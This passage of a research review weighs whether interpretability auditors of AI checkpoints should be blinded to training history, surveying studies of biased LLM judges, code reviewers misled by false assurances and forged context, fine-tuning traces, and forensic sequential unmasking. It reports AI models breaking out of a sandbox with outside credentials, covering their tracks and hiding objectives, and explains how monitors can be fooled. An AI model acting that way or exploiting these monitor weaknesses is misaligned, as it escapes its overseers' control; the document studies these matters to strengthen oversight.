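| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 (9) | −0.07 | −0.13 to 0.00 | −5.7 |
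| Llama 3.3 (70) | −0.03 | −0.05 to 0.00 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw an earlier score, though the drop was tiny for two of them. The intervals that end at 0.00 narrowly exclude zero before rounding. The two increases in pass rate could be due to chance. The effect on decisions was largest for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which passed identical answers far less often. Scores dropped least for code review, by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.28 for creative writing, 0.32 for summaries and 0.34 for factual questions.

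A judge can reasonably mark an answer down if it believes an earlier reviewer gave it 2 out of 5. But a judge that used the earlier score as evidence should mark the answer down more for a 1.0 than for a 3.9. In a test of GPT-4.1 on one piece of creative writing, the size of the earlier score made almost no difference. On a summary of a text about relativity, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by about 0.27. In both cases, the new score is no longer an independent opinion.

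The condition that mentions only a revision is the closest to telling an auditor that a developer has retrained a checkpoint. It generally lowered scores less than the condition with an earlier score. In the GPT-4.1 test on creative writing, the average fell from 5.00 to 4.80 when the judge read that the text was a revision, and to 4.36 when it also saw an earlier score. The researchers chose that text because it showed a strong effect, so the 0.20 drop is not typical.

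They also tested GPT-4.1 on 222 commercial messages that an earlier program had put in the wrong category. It corrected 21.6 per cent with no history and 23.0 per cent when told of a revision, a difference of three messages. When it also saw the wrong label, it corrected only 11.3 per cent. Comparing the last two conditions doesn't isolate the effect of the label or score, because the researchers also added an attempt number and changed the layout.

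All the earlier scores were below the pass mark, so this experiment can't show what a favourable history does. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) tested a favourable history. Its judges chose the better of two pieces of code, and in one condition a note described the first as a refined revision, edited for clarity and correctness, and the second as the original draft. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, chose correctly.

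| Task | Label on the right answer: without → with | Label on the wrong answer: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 67.5% → 76.7% | 75.4% → 65.5% |
| Repairing code | 74.4% → 84.0% | 79.8% → 67.5% |
| Writing tests for code | 58.4% → 57.8% | 71.1% → 69.8% |

In two of the three tasks, the label made the judge more likely to favour whichever answer carried it. On the hardest repairs, putting it on the wrong answer cut accuracy from 54.5 to 36.7 per cent. Merely mentioning revision lowered GPT-4.1's score for one text, whereas describing a successful revision made another judge more favourable. "We retrained this checkpoint" and "we fixed this checkpoint" may likewise have opposite effects on an auditor. Zhao and colleagues report that a general-purpose Qwen judge gave a verdict in the required format on only about 44 per cent of inputs, so these accuracy figures may describe an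 unusual subset.

### Code reviewers told about the author, the stakes or an earlier verdict

A language model that checks code for security flaws often sees who wrote the code, what earlier tools reported and how someone phrased the task. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) kept the code fixed and changed only this context. Its main test used 435 C and C++ functions with a known vulnerability and 435 safe counterparts.

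Each kind of context had a reassuring and an alarming version. The code's author was either a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer. The stated stakes were either that recognising safe code prevents needless delays or that missing a flaw can lead to a security breach. An earlier automated analysis had marked the code either safe or vulnerable. The table shows the percentage of vulnerable functions each model flagged with the alarming version, minus the percentage it flagged with the reassuring one.

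| Model | Author | Stakes | Earlier verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 4 | +12.6 | +36.3 | +9.2 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | +17.6 | +35.0 | +40.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +16.9 | +19.8 | +25.4 |
| Qwen3 Coder | +21.6 | +25.5 | +27.7 |
| Mistral 3 | +23.5 | +29.7 | −9.4 |
| GPT 5.2 | −4.4 | +21.5 | −9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 | +13.6 | +28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.8 | +19.9 | +4.3 |

Only the stakes moved all eight models in the same direction. Nearly all of that effect came from the reassuring statement about delays, which lowered detection by an average of 25 points compared with a neutral request. The warning about a breach made almost no difference. The statement about delays is the closest any of these experiments comes to telling an auditor that a launch is waiting. The result suggests that mentioning the consequences of a false alarm could reduce detection more than mentioning the consequences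 of a miss improves it, at least for a model that already treats finding flaws as its job.

Reassuring information about the code's author also accounted for most of the effect in some models. Mistral's detection fell by 17.5 points when the author was described as a security engineer and rose by only 6 when the author was described as a junior developer. Reassuring verdicts had less effect when they were worded more softly. Marking the code "SAFE" cut detection by 18 points for Qwen3 Coder and 12 for Claude, but saying that it had passed security checks cut it by only 5 and 2.

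GPT 5.2 moved the other way, flagging fewer vulnerable functions when an earlier analysis had marked them vulnerable. Mistral did the same, but when told only that the code had failed its checks, it flagged 21.6 points more than when told the code had passed. Claude responded little to the author's seniority overall, but it found 12 vulnerabilities only when the author was junior and 15 only when the author was senior. Shahriar and colleagues interpret this as two opposing influences, though a model whose answers vary from run to run would also produce some changes in each direction.

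Context mattered more when a flaw was hard to see. The difference between a reassuring and an alarming verdict averaged 16.8 points for flaws that require following what a program does over several steps, and 10.5 for flaws with a recognisable pattern. For information about the author, the averages were 17.0 and 8.6 respectively. This agrees with most of the forensic research on ambiguous evidence, and a weak sign of concealment in a model is probably more like the harder kind of flaw.

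### Willingness to flag and ability to tell

Shahriar and colleagues conclude that context changes a model's threshold for flagging code but not how well it tells vulnerable code from safe code. Across 48 combinations of model, context and wording, each one-point increase in the percentage of vulnerable functions flagged came with a 0.994-point increase in the percentage of safe functions flagged.

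This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the models could barely tell vulnerable functions from safe ones to begin with. Half of all the functions were vulnerable, and among those the models flagged, the share was only 49 to 55 per cent. Even at 55 per cent, a model that flags 80 per cent of the vulnerable functions also flags 65 per cent of the safe ones. If a judge can't tell the two kinds apart at all, any change in its threshold must change the rates at which it flags them by the same amount. The result shows that context did not give these models an ability they lacked, but it doesn't show how context affects a competent auditor.

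The judge in Zhao and colleagues' experiment had some skill at the task, so the "refined revision" label could have made it less accurate. The label changed which answer the judge preferred but lowered its overall accuracy only slightly. Averaged over both placements of the label, accuracy fell from 71.5 to 71.1 per cent when judging new code and from 77.1 to 75.8 per cent when judging repairs. The super-recogniser's messages had much the same effect on people comparing faces.

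Liu and Gao found a case in which more than the threshold seems to change. They gave models the same kind of functions with notes from a program that analyses code. Some notes were true, and others falsely listed a missing safety check as present or an existing one as missing. They compared each false note with true notes about the same operations.

False assurances lowered the share of vulnerable functions that the model deepseek-chat caught from 75 to 64 per cent. False alarms made it more accurate, raising the share of safe functions it cleared from 67 to 79 per cent. It often looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. It disputed 80 per cent of false alarms but only 28 per cent of false assurances. When separately asked to check every claim, it refuted 79 per cent of the false alarms and 76 per cent of the false assurances, so its failure to dispute false assurances in the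 audit came mostly from not checking them.

The researchers then wrote down a prediction and tested it on seven new models. False assurances raised the share of "safe" verdicts by 11 points on average, while false alarms lowered the share of "vulnerable" verdicts by 6. The difference went the predicted way in six of the seven models. The exception, Kimi K2.6, flagged nearly everything whichever note it received. If the notes had only changed the models' willingness to flag code, verdicts would have moved about equally towards both kinds of claim. A specific claim that the code is safe appears instead to end the search for vulnerabilities. In an audit, "the retraining removed the deception" is an assurance of this kind.

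Context can also change a judge's reasons. Shahriar and colleagues examined nine vulnerable functions that GPT 5.2 had cleared but flagged when told that a security engineer had written them. It identified the real flaw in two, was partly right about two and invented a flaw in the other five. *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (2026) found that scores and descriptions changed together when language models reviewed academic work. When guidance about scoring corrected a score that had been too low, the review shifted towards describing strengths by 0.125 on a measure of strengths against weaknesses, compared with 0.022 when the score stayed too low. This doesn't show whether the score or the description changed first. Still, if an auditor already knew a model's history, asking them to describe a feature before giving a verdict would not keep that history from influencing the description.

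### Warnings, step-by-step reasoning and separate checks

The easiest alternative to withholding information is to tell the judge to ignore it. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1 on the summary about relativity. An earlier score lowered the new one by 0.43 without any precaution, and by 0.46 when the judge was instructed to disregard earlier scores and revision history. Requiring the judge to assess each criterion step by step increased the drop to 0.63. With the instruction, the size of the earlier score no longer mattered, so a researcher who checked only for that would have concluded that the instruction worked.

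The warning worked better on commercial messages. The researchers took 219 messages that the earlier program had labelled correctly and showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label for each.

| Instruction | Accuracy with no history | Accuracy with a wrong label | Right answers that changed to the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 68.5% | 10.2% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 68.0% | 62.6% | 13.4% |
| Warning | 74.4% | 74.4% | 4.3% |

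The warning removed the average loss of accuracy here, but some verdicts still changed. On the 222 messages with wrong labels, it roughly halved the tendency to repeat the old label. The same judge thus responded to a similarly worded warning in one task but not in another, and neither result is enough to recommend warnings in general.

Warnings also fail when someone deliberately misleads the judge. Shahriar and colleagues forged the details that accompany a code change, including a trusted author's address and a list of passed checks. The models then missed up to 97 per cent of the vulnerabilities they had found without the forgery, and instructing them to ignore such details did not prevent this.

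Liu and Gao tested four strategies, and the best one, rewording the program's assurances as claims to verify, raised detection under false assurances from 64 to 82 per cent. On 192 new pairs of functions, it raised detection only from 38 to 45 per cent, which could be chance, so the first result may have overstated the benefit. Printing the line of code that contradicted a false note didn't help either, because the models did not use it unless asked to check.

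Checking the claims in a separate request before the audit worked better. The first request asked for each claim to be compared with the code, and the second asked for the audit and listed which claims had been refuted. On 300 unseen pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54 to 66 per cent, without hurting performance when the notes were true. For a second model, qwen-plus, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant. Having the model judge the code before it saw any notes helped it use true notes but gave little protection against false assurances.

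Another option is to have a second model review the first one's reasoning. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested this with nine models and four biases. The best single reviewer raised the result only from 0.805 to 0.824. Different reviewers worked best for different biases, but choosing a reviewer on that basis requires knowing in advance which bias is present. Kimi-K2.5 resisted several biases but was poor at catching them in another model's reasoning.

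Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that leaving out irrelevant history is the most direct safeguard where the workflow allows it. However, when Liu and Gao removed all the program's assurances, the models did no better on cases where the assurances had been false. Where the assurances had been true, the models caught 10 percentage points fewer of the vulnerable functions. Withholding information helps only if it is irrelevant or misleading, and a developer doesn't always know whether it is.

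### How far the results apply to interpretability audits

These judges read prose and source code, not activations. The difference matters less when a language-model auditor receives evidence as text, such as feature labels and verbal descriptions of activations, because reading it is much like grading prose. The experiments provide little evidence about probe scores that are checked against a fixed threshold.

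Liu and Gao wrote their false assurances about code so that anyone could refute them by reading the function, and they suspect that real errors are harder to catch. An interpretability auditor couldn't refute a claim that retraining had removed a model's deception by reading a few lines of its weights, so false reassurance could have a larger effect in an audit.

Effects vary so much between models that an average means little. Among the three Llama judges, the smallest showed a clear drop after an earlier score and the two larger ones showed almost none, so size is no guide. The effect on a single model can also vary with the material. False assurances had no effect on qwen-plus in Liu and Gao's first set of functions, but lowered its detection by 11 points on a later set. A developer would have to test its own auditing model on its own kind of evidence, and test again after replacing the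 model.

The experiments on language models don't show how strongly human auditors would react to outside information. They also didn't test how different briefings affect an agent that chooses what to investigate. The judges assessed material that researchers had chosen, but outside information can also change what an agent looks for, as the summaries of earlier tests did for AuditBench's agent.

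## What the training history adds to an audit, and whether it can be hidden

Outside information misled many of the people and language models in these experiments. But a checkpoint's training history also includes evidence an auditor can examine, such as the version from before a retraining and the data the developer used. Withholding the history removes that evidence along with a possible source of bias.

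### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, and many interventions take this form. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied what it leaves behind in a model's activations. Their method needs the versions from before and after fine-tuning, but not the training data:

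1. Run 10,000 pieces of ordinary text through both versions, and record the activations halfway through the network for the first five tokens of each piece.
2. At each position, subtract the earlier version's activation from the later one's and average the results: δ = mean(h after − h before).
3. Insert δ into a prompt whose pattern leads the model to name whatever the inserted vector resembles, and list the likeliest words.
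4. Add a multiple of δ to the activations while the fine-tuned model answers 20 unrelated requests. Use the largest multiple that leaves the text coherent.

One model had been trained on risky financial advice. When the researchers steered it this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote a pitch for high-growth stocks.

To test how much such output reveals, the researchers gave it to an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 and asked the agent to describe what 33 fine-tuned models had learned. Twenty had learned false facts, six had learned from harmful advice, six were hiding a secret word in a guessing game, and one had learned to love cats. Other agents received only the models' ordinary answers to the same 20 requests. A grading model, given the correct answers, scored each description from 1 to 5. A score of 2 generally meant the agent had found the broad subject,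 and higher scores required specific details.

| What the agent had | Further prompts allowed | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Every further prompt went to both versions of the model, so the agents without activation differences could also compare old behaviour with new. The experiment therefore measures how much it helps to compare the versions' internals. It doesn't measure how much a developer's account of its changes would help, because the researchers gave no agent any hint about the subject. They also used an automated agent partly to keep their own expectations out of the interpretation.

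In a smaller test with ten models, the researchers compared each model with a much earlier version, from before it had learned to chat. The agent did about as well, so an auditor may not need the immediate predecessor.

The traces were this clear because each model's fine-tuning data shared a subject. A model can lower its training error by representing that subject all the time, even when it reads unrelated text. When the researchers replaced this component with the earlier version's, all three models they tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text. Broad chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace. A release candidate has gone through a lot of broad training, so comparing its versions would probably reveal less than these figures suggest.

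### What a clean result is worth

An auditor who finds nothing needs to know how often the method would miss a real problem. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found in *The Model Organism Lottery* that this rate depends heavily on how the model acquired the problem. They implanted three harmless behaviours in small models (about one billion parameters): belief in eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions.

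The researchers taught each behaviour in seven ways. They used three kinds of training data: example conversations, documents such as news articles and advertisements, and pairs of better and worse answers, which they used for direct preference optimisation. Using each kind both alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data gave six methods. In the seventh, they worked the behaviour into the pairs of answers that the model's original developer had used.

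The researchers adjusted the training until models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. With few exceptions, the rates for the first six methods were within six percentage points of the rate for the seventh, so differences in detection mostly reflect how a model learned the behaviour. The researchers also trained 96 student models on answers from other models that had the behaviour.

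An activation oracle, a tool that answers questions about a model's activations, identified the behaviour in 41.1 per cent of attempts on directly trained models and 16.3 per cent on students. The rate was 5.6 per cent for students of models trained on pairs of answers. The oracle had to work from prompts that did not trigger the behaviour.

Suppose one checkpoint in ten has a problem and an auditor using the oracle wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound models. A clean report is then much stronger evidence that a model is sound at some of the detection rates above than at others.

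| How the model acquired the problem | Problems caught | Chance of a problem after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Direct training | 41.1% | 6.4% |
| Learning from a trained model's answers | 16.3% | 8.9% |
| Learning from the answers of a model trained on pairs | 5.6% | 9.9% |

In the last case, the audit barely changes the original 10 per cent. Someone who knows nothing about the training can't tell which row applies, and could mistake a nearly worthless clean report for a useful one.

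However, knowing the method helps less than the table suggests. The ranking of the methods from easiest to hardest to detect changed with the behaviour and the type of model, and even when the researchers taught the submarine habit with newly generated data. The most consistent finding was that student models, and models with the behaviour worked into their original training, were hard to interpret.

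Mixing in unrelated data made detection by the oracle harder in two of eight comparisons, made it easier in two and had little effect in four. Minder and colleagues, by contrast, found much weaker traces after adding just one unrelated example for every ten fine-tuning examples. A developer therefore can't predict a miss rate from a description of the training. It would have to measure the rate on similar models, and tiny models trained to prefer Italian food are a poor guide to detecting deception in a large one.

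Whoever decides how much to trust a clean report needs this history, but the auditor who describes a feature does not. The same is true of training that suppresses a signal.

The study also suggests that a judge who knows what behaviour to look for could find words related to it just as readily in models that never learned it. For two of the tools, a language model that did not know the behaviour interpreted the output, and a second model compared its guess with the truth. The other two tools list words associated with an activation, and a judge that already knew the behaviour scored these words directly. To see how much such a judge would find by chance, the researchers had it score models with a different behaviour. With one of the word-listing tools, many of the genuine scores in the mixing comparisons were no higher than these chance scores.

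### The argument for telling auditors more

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than a model's answers. They call for access to its internals and to information about its development, such as code, training data, methods and the results of internal tests. They call the second kind "outside-the-box" access and give several reasons for it:

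- Code and training settings save auditors work. Fine-tuning a large model can require settings that a developer took weeks or months to find.
- Methods can point to likely flaws. If an unrepresentative group of people produced the training data, the model may have absorbed that group's biases.
- Internal test results help auditors choose tests that the developer has not already run.
- Training data helps auditors trace a problem to its source. Researchers found hateful and abusive material in widely used datasets only by examining the data.

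They also say that auditors can better judge an attempt to fix a flaw if they have its details, including the fine-tuning data and the old and new weights. Blinding an auditor to interventions would withhold this information.

These are good reasons, but they mostly concern where to look and how to run a test. The same information could still influence how an auditor interprets an unclear signal. An auditor can check some items on the list by running tests on old weights and searching training data, and may find that the developer was wrong about either. Internal test results are more like the earlier scores that lowered language-model judges' grades, though they can also narrow a search, as summaries of earlier tests did for AuditBench's agent. A developer could therefore share the weights and data but withhold its conclusion that the fix worked, at least until the auditor has recorded a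 first interpretation.

There is little direct evidence that knowing a model's training history improves an audit. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that in the game run by Marks and colleagues, successful auditors had the model's weights and training data, while the team that missed the hidden objective could only query the model. Because the successful auditors had both, the game can't show how much the data contributed.

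Goyal and colleagues separately measured how much other resources help. They trained small networks to detect lies told by four language models, and varied how much of each model's internals a detector could see, how many examples it learned from, and how large it was. Each detector's score was the probability that it rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so guessing would score 0.5. Access to the layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less.

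The detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not seen in training. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Training on more examples of the original kind often made the new kinds harder to detect, and access to more layers had the same effect for one kind. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the detectors had partly learned to recognise an instruction to lie, because the training examples came from models instructed to lie.

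The researchers did not vary what the auditor knew about training, although they name documentation and training data as resources their method could cover. Their result is still relevant because whether a lie detector works on a model may depend on how that model came to lie, which is part of its training history. An auditor given detailed information about one kind of deception could also become better at finding that kind and worse at finding others.

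### Whether an auditor can work out the history anyway

Blinding fails if auditors can infer the training history from the model itself. Late training on a narrow dataset is the easiest to detect. Minder and colleagues' agent identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 82 per cent of models without sending them any prompts of its own. An auditor with the same tools might well discover that the last round of training concerned deception.

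A developer could hide the intervention better by mixing the fine-tuning data with unrelated text. When Minder and colleagues mixed the two in equal amounts, none of the agents averaged a score above 2. But one of the models then learned the intended facts less well, and few developers would weaken a safety fix to blind an auditor. Mixing also gave inconsistent results in the later study, so it is an unreliable way to hide the intervention.

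Both studies examined models that had acquired a behaviour, so neither tested whether training that removes a behaviour leaves an equally readable trace. Even if it does, words about deception in that trace might show that the training concerned deception but not whether it succeeded.

The method also requires an earlier version of the model, so a developer could protect the blinding by refusing to supply one. That would weaken the audit considerably, because Szablewski and colleagues got their best results from comparing versions. They point out that many leading models have no natural reference version, so auditors of those models can't make this kind of comparison even if they aren't blinded. Supplying two unlabelled versions would probably not protect the blinding for long, because the difference in one direction produces text like the fine-tuning data, which would suggest which version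 came later.

Behaviour is another clue to which version of a model an auditor is examining. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives Anthropic's results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to limit what a model can reach. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. If the scenarios were independent, an auditor could run 20 of them and attribute two or fewer such cases to Mythos 5.2 and more than two to Mythos 5. This rule would correctly identify Mythos 5.2 about 98 per cent of the time and Mythos 5 more than 99 per cent of the time. Checkpoints of one model may differ less than these separate releases do, but Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, in which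 only earlier versions covered their tracks, suggests that checkpoints can also differ a lot.

A model's outputs may also describe its training. Minder and colleagues' agents did very well on the guessing-game models without seeing any activations, because those models' outputs openly discussed the game. A release candidate's outputs might similarly include its product name. Such statements can also mislead. In the study by Prasanna and colleagues, sound models' outputs included made-up goals when the models were told not to deny having one.

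Capability is an imperfect clue to which checkpoint is the release candidate, because developers do not always release the strongest version. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes a statement that the early version tested by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, was stronger at AI research than the released model.

Auditors can sometimes tell from the schedule that a model is about to go into use. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic added a 24-hour period of alignment tests, with a team that included interpretability researchers, before staff could use the model in agentic tools.

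The auditor's tools can also reveal information about the model's training history. *White-Box Interpretability*, another part of the same summary, says that Anthropic trained the sparse autoencoder on a snapshot from late in the model's development. An autoencoder probably fits the checkpoint it was trained on best, so an auditor could infer from a poor fit that the checkpoint under examination is a different one.

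Codenames hide little if auditors also have other facts about the models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR received the names Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 for unreleased Anthropic models that had different names inside the company. But METR also knew when each training run had ended, so it could put the models in order. The codenames were more likely meant to keep the models secret than to prevent bias.

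Complete blinding to a checkpoint's history is therefore unlikely to last through a long audit with good tools. Taylor and colleagues had to forbid auditors from working out where the models came from, and they relied on the auditors' honesty. Partial blinding is more realistic. Even if an auditor suspects that some retraining concerned deception, the developer can still avoid saying that it worked. False assurances of that kind did the most harm in the code-review experiments. A developer could measure how well the blinding held by asking auditors at the end to guess each checkpoint's history.

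### What developers and outside evaluators disclose

A search of material that developers and evaluators published in 2025 and 2026 found no statement of what interpretability auditors knew about a model's training when they interpreted its internals. It also found no developer that described blinding its interpretability auditors as a safeguard. System cards are long, so the search could have missed a remark in one of them.

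Anthropic's own staff do much of this work. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes using activation oracles and sparse autoencoder features in its alignment assessment. People who work beside the training team could easily know which problems it has been trying to fix, but how much they know is undocumented.

Anthropic did not publish the training data or methods of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article about their release. Commercial secrecy thus keeps this information from members of the public who study these models, and they also lack the access to internals that an interpretability audit requires.

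Developers have recently moved towards telling selected evaluators more. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It gives them deep access to information it won't publish, including some about training.

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees now have access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the bottom tier carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish, while those in the middle tier receive more information. The tiers exist for reasons of trust and confidentiality, but a developer could also use them to compare blinded and informed auditors.

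The view behind this policy is that more access leads to better judgement. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that reviewers with more access can form a clearer picture. He was discussing the speed of AI research at the company, and on that subject he is probably right, because outsiders can hardly study it without internal data.

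Even with that access, much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Readers can't check how METR chose between those interpretations, because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative.

Evaluators don't always adopt a developer's conclusions after seeing them. METR staff read a private version of Anthropic's own assessment for their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. A single partial disagreement can't show whether they would have been more critical if they had examined the evidence before reading the assessment.

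Other outside investigations have been far more restricted. Goyal and colleagues describe the inquiry held after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed beforehand, and they could not query the main model involved.

An audit report could at least state what its auditors knew. Casper and colleagues argue that properly interpreting an audit requires knowing the auditors' access and methods. Goyal and colleagues mention a proposal for "audit cards" that would record the type and level of access. The cards could also list which interventions the auditors had heard about and when they learned of them.

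The omission matters for how developers argue that a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives several grounds for thinking that its models have no severe hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour in general. One is that the specific training processes were somewhat unlikely to produce it, and another is that the alignment assessment makes it unlikely. These two grounds fully support each other only if the assessment did not depend on beliefs about the training.

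Suppose the prior chance of such misalignment is 10 per cent and each ground alone has a likelihood ratio of 1/4. If the grounds are independent, together they lower the chance to 0.7 per cent. If the assessors found the model reassuring only because they knew how Anthropic had trained it, the second ground adds nothing and the chance is 2.7 per cent, almost four times as high. The real dependence is probably somewhere in between, and an outside reader cannot estimate it without a record of what the assessors knew.

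## Sequential unmasking in forensic laboratories and in a model audit

A developer that can't hide a model's history for a whole audit can still delay telling the auditors about it. Forensic scientists delay information through a procedure called sequential unmasking. Examiners record their interpretation of the evidence before they learn anything else, then receive further information in a fixed order.

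### From DNA mixtures to any forensic evidence

Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed the procedure for DNA laboratories. They worried that an analyst who already has the suspect's profile while interpreting an unclear mixture may find the suspect in it. Their proposal puts the work in this order:

1. The analyst interprets the crime-scene sample alone. This means listing its alleles (the genetic variants the test detects), judging how many people contributed, and estimating how likely the test is to have missed something. The analyst writes down which alleles would include or exclude a person.
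2. The analyst learns the profile of anyone whose DNA ought to be there, such as the victim, and writes down again what would include or exclude anyone else.
3. The laboratory calculates how common people who fit that description are in the population.
4. The analyst sees the suspects' profiles.

The laboratory commits to what will count as a match, and how much weight a match will carry, before the suspect's profile arrives. A case manager who knows the investigation decides what to test and how, and keeps irrelevant facts from the analyst.

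The 2008 version of sequential unmasking let analysts change their first interpretation any number of times if they documented each change. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, pointed out that a documented change can still be biased. Their version, linear sequential unmasking, limits changes but doesn't forbid them, because examiners need to be able to correct plain mistakes. A laboratory could cap the proportion of the analysis that examiners may change, or let them add to their notes but not delete from them.

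In their most developed option, examiners state how confident they are in each judgement before they see the reference sample. They may later revise a tentative judgement, but the laboratory could prohibit changes to a confident one or require blind review by a second examiner. Many low-confidence judgements are also an early sign that the reference sample could easily sway the examiner. In such cases, several examiners could interpret the evidence independently and agree on a reading before any of them sees the reference.

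Dror and Kukucka (2021), in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, extended the method to work that may involve no comparison, such as autopsies. Their version also aims to reduce inconsistency that has nothing to do with bias. It orders information by three criteria:

- **Biasing power** is how strongly the information inclines an examiner towards one conclusion.
- **Objectivity** is how little its meaning varies from one examiner to another.
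- **Relevance** is how essential it is to the task.

Examiners start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, turned these criteria into a worksheet for rating information from 1 to 5 on each. Drawing on published experiments, they rated a suspect's confession 5 for both biasing power and irrelevance, and the crime-scene sample 1 for both.

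The criteria don't always determine the order of review. In *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024) asked 52 legal psychologists how they would review a child's allegation of abuse. Nineteen would read the interview transcript, then watch the recording, then read the suspect's statement. Sixteen would watch the recording before reading the transcript. Some called the recording the unbiased original, while others feared the child's visible emotions would bias them.

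The FBI changed its own fingerprint procedure after a famous mistake. Its examiners had declared with "100%" certainty that a print from the Madrid train bombings belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. According to Quigley-McBride and colleagues, four things could have biased them:

- A database search had picked out Mayfield's print as similar.
- The examiners compared the two prints side by side without first analysing each alone.
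- They knew he was on an FBI watch list.
- The colleagues who checked the result knew what the first examiner had concluded.

The Inspector General found that the side-by-side comparison had probably encouraged circular reasoning. According to Dror, the FBI moved partly in response to those findings to a linear procedure, in which examiners analyse the crime-scene print before they see the suspect's. That procedure addresses the side-by-side comparison, but the watch list and the informed checkers require other safeguards.

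### Case managers and blind re-examination

*Developing Effective Methods for Addressing Contextual Bias in Forensic Science* (2018) summarises an American project that studied three safeguards for bloodstain and handwriting analysis. The last column of the table is inferred from how each safeguard works.

| Safeguard | How it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Case manager | A fully informed manager gives the examiner only what the task requires | Relevant information, such as the suspect's print, can still bias the examiner |
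| Sequential unmasking | The examiner records key judgements before potentially biasing information arrives | The information can still influence the final judgement |
| Blind re-examination | A second examiner repeats key judgements without the context | Nobody re-examines evidence that the first examiner overlooked |

A laboratory can combine these procedures, as the 2008 proposal did with the first two. In the Mayfield case, a case manager could have kept the watch list from the examiners, and blind re-examination would have made the check independent.

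A 1984 experiment, which Krane and colleagues describe in a reply to a critic, shows how much such safeguards might achieve. Twelve trained document examiners, four of them already qualified to testify in court, studied three forged cheques. Six received potentially biasing case information and handwriting from one suspect. Four of them wrongly concluded that he had signed the cheques, one was undecided and one cleared him. The other six received no case information and handwriting from three suspects, and all six correctly cleared all three. A gap this large would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time. Because the two groups differed in both case information and number of suspects, the experiment can't show which change helped more.

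In an evidence line-up, an examiner receives several samples, some known to be innocent. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* lists line-ups among the techniques that laboratories could use alongside linear sequential unmasking. Quigley-McBride and colleagues rate the biasing power of a single suspect's sample at 4 and that of a line-up at 2, but note that line-ups make examiners more conservative.

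### Whether the order of information helps

There is less evidence for the sequence itself. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) tested it in *Bias is persistent* with 308 people, most of whom had no experience of risk assessment. Participants used a checklist that predicts reoffending to assess a fictional man imprisoned for raping a colleague. The checklist put his risk below average, and participants then said how closely their own assessment would follow it.

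One group received only the facts that the checklist needed. A second group also read irrelevant information before using the checklist, and a third read it after the checklist but before giving a final assessment. The irrelevant information biased people's assessments. The data were about 23 times more probable if the information had an effect than if it had none. Delaying it did not help, and the data were about six times more probable if the delay made no difference than if it did.

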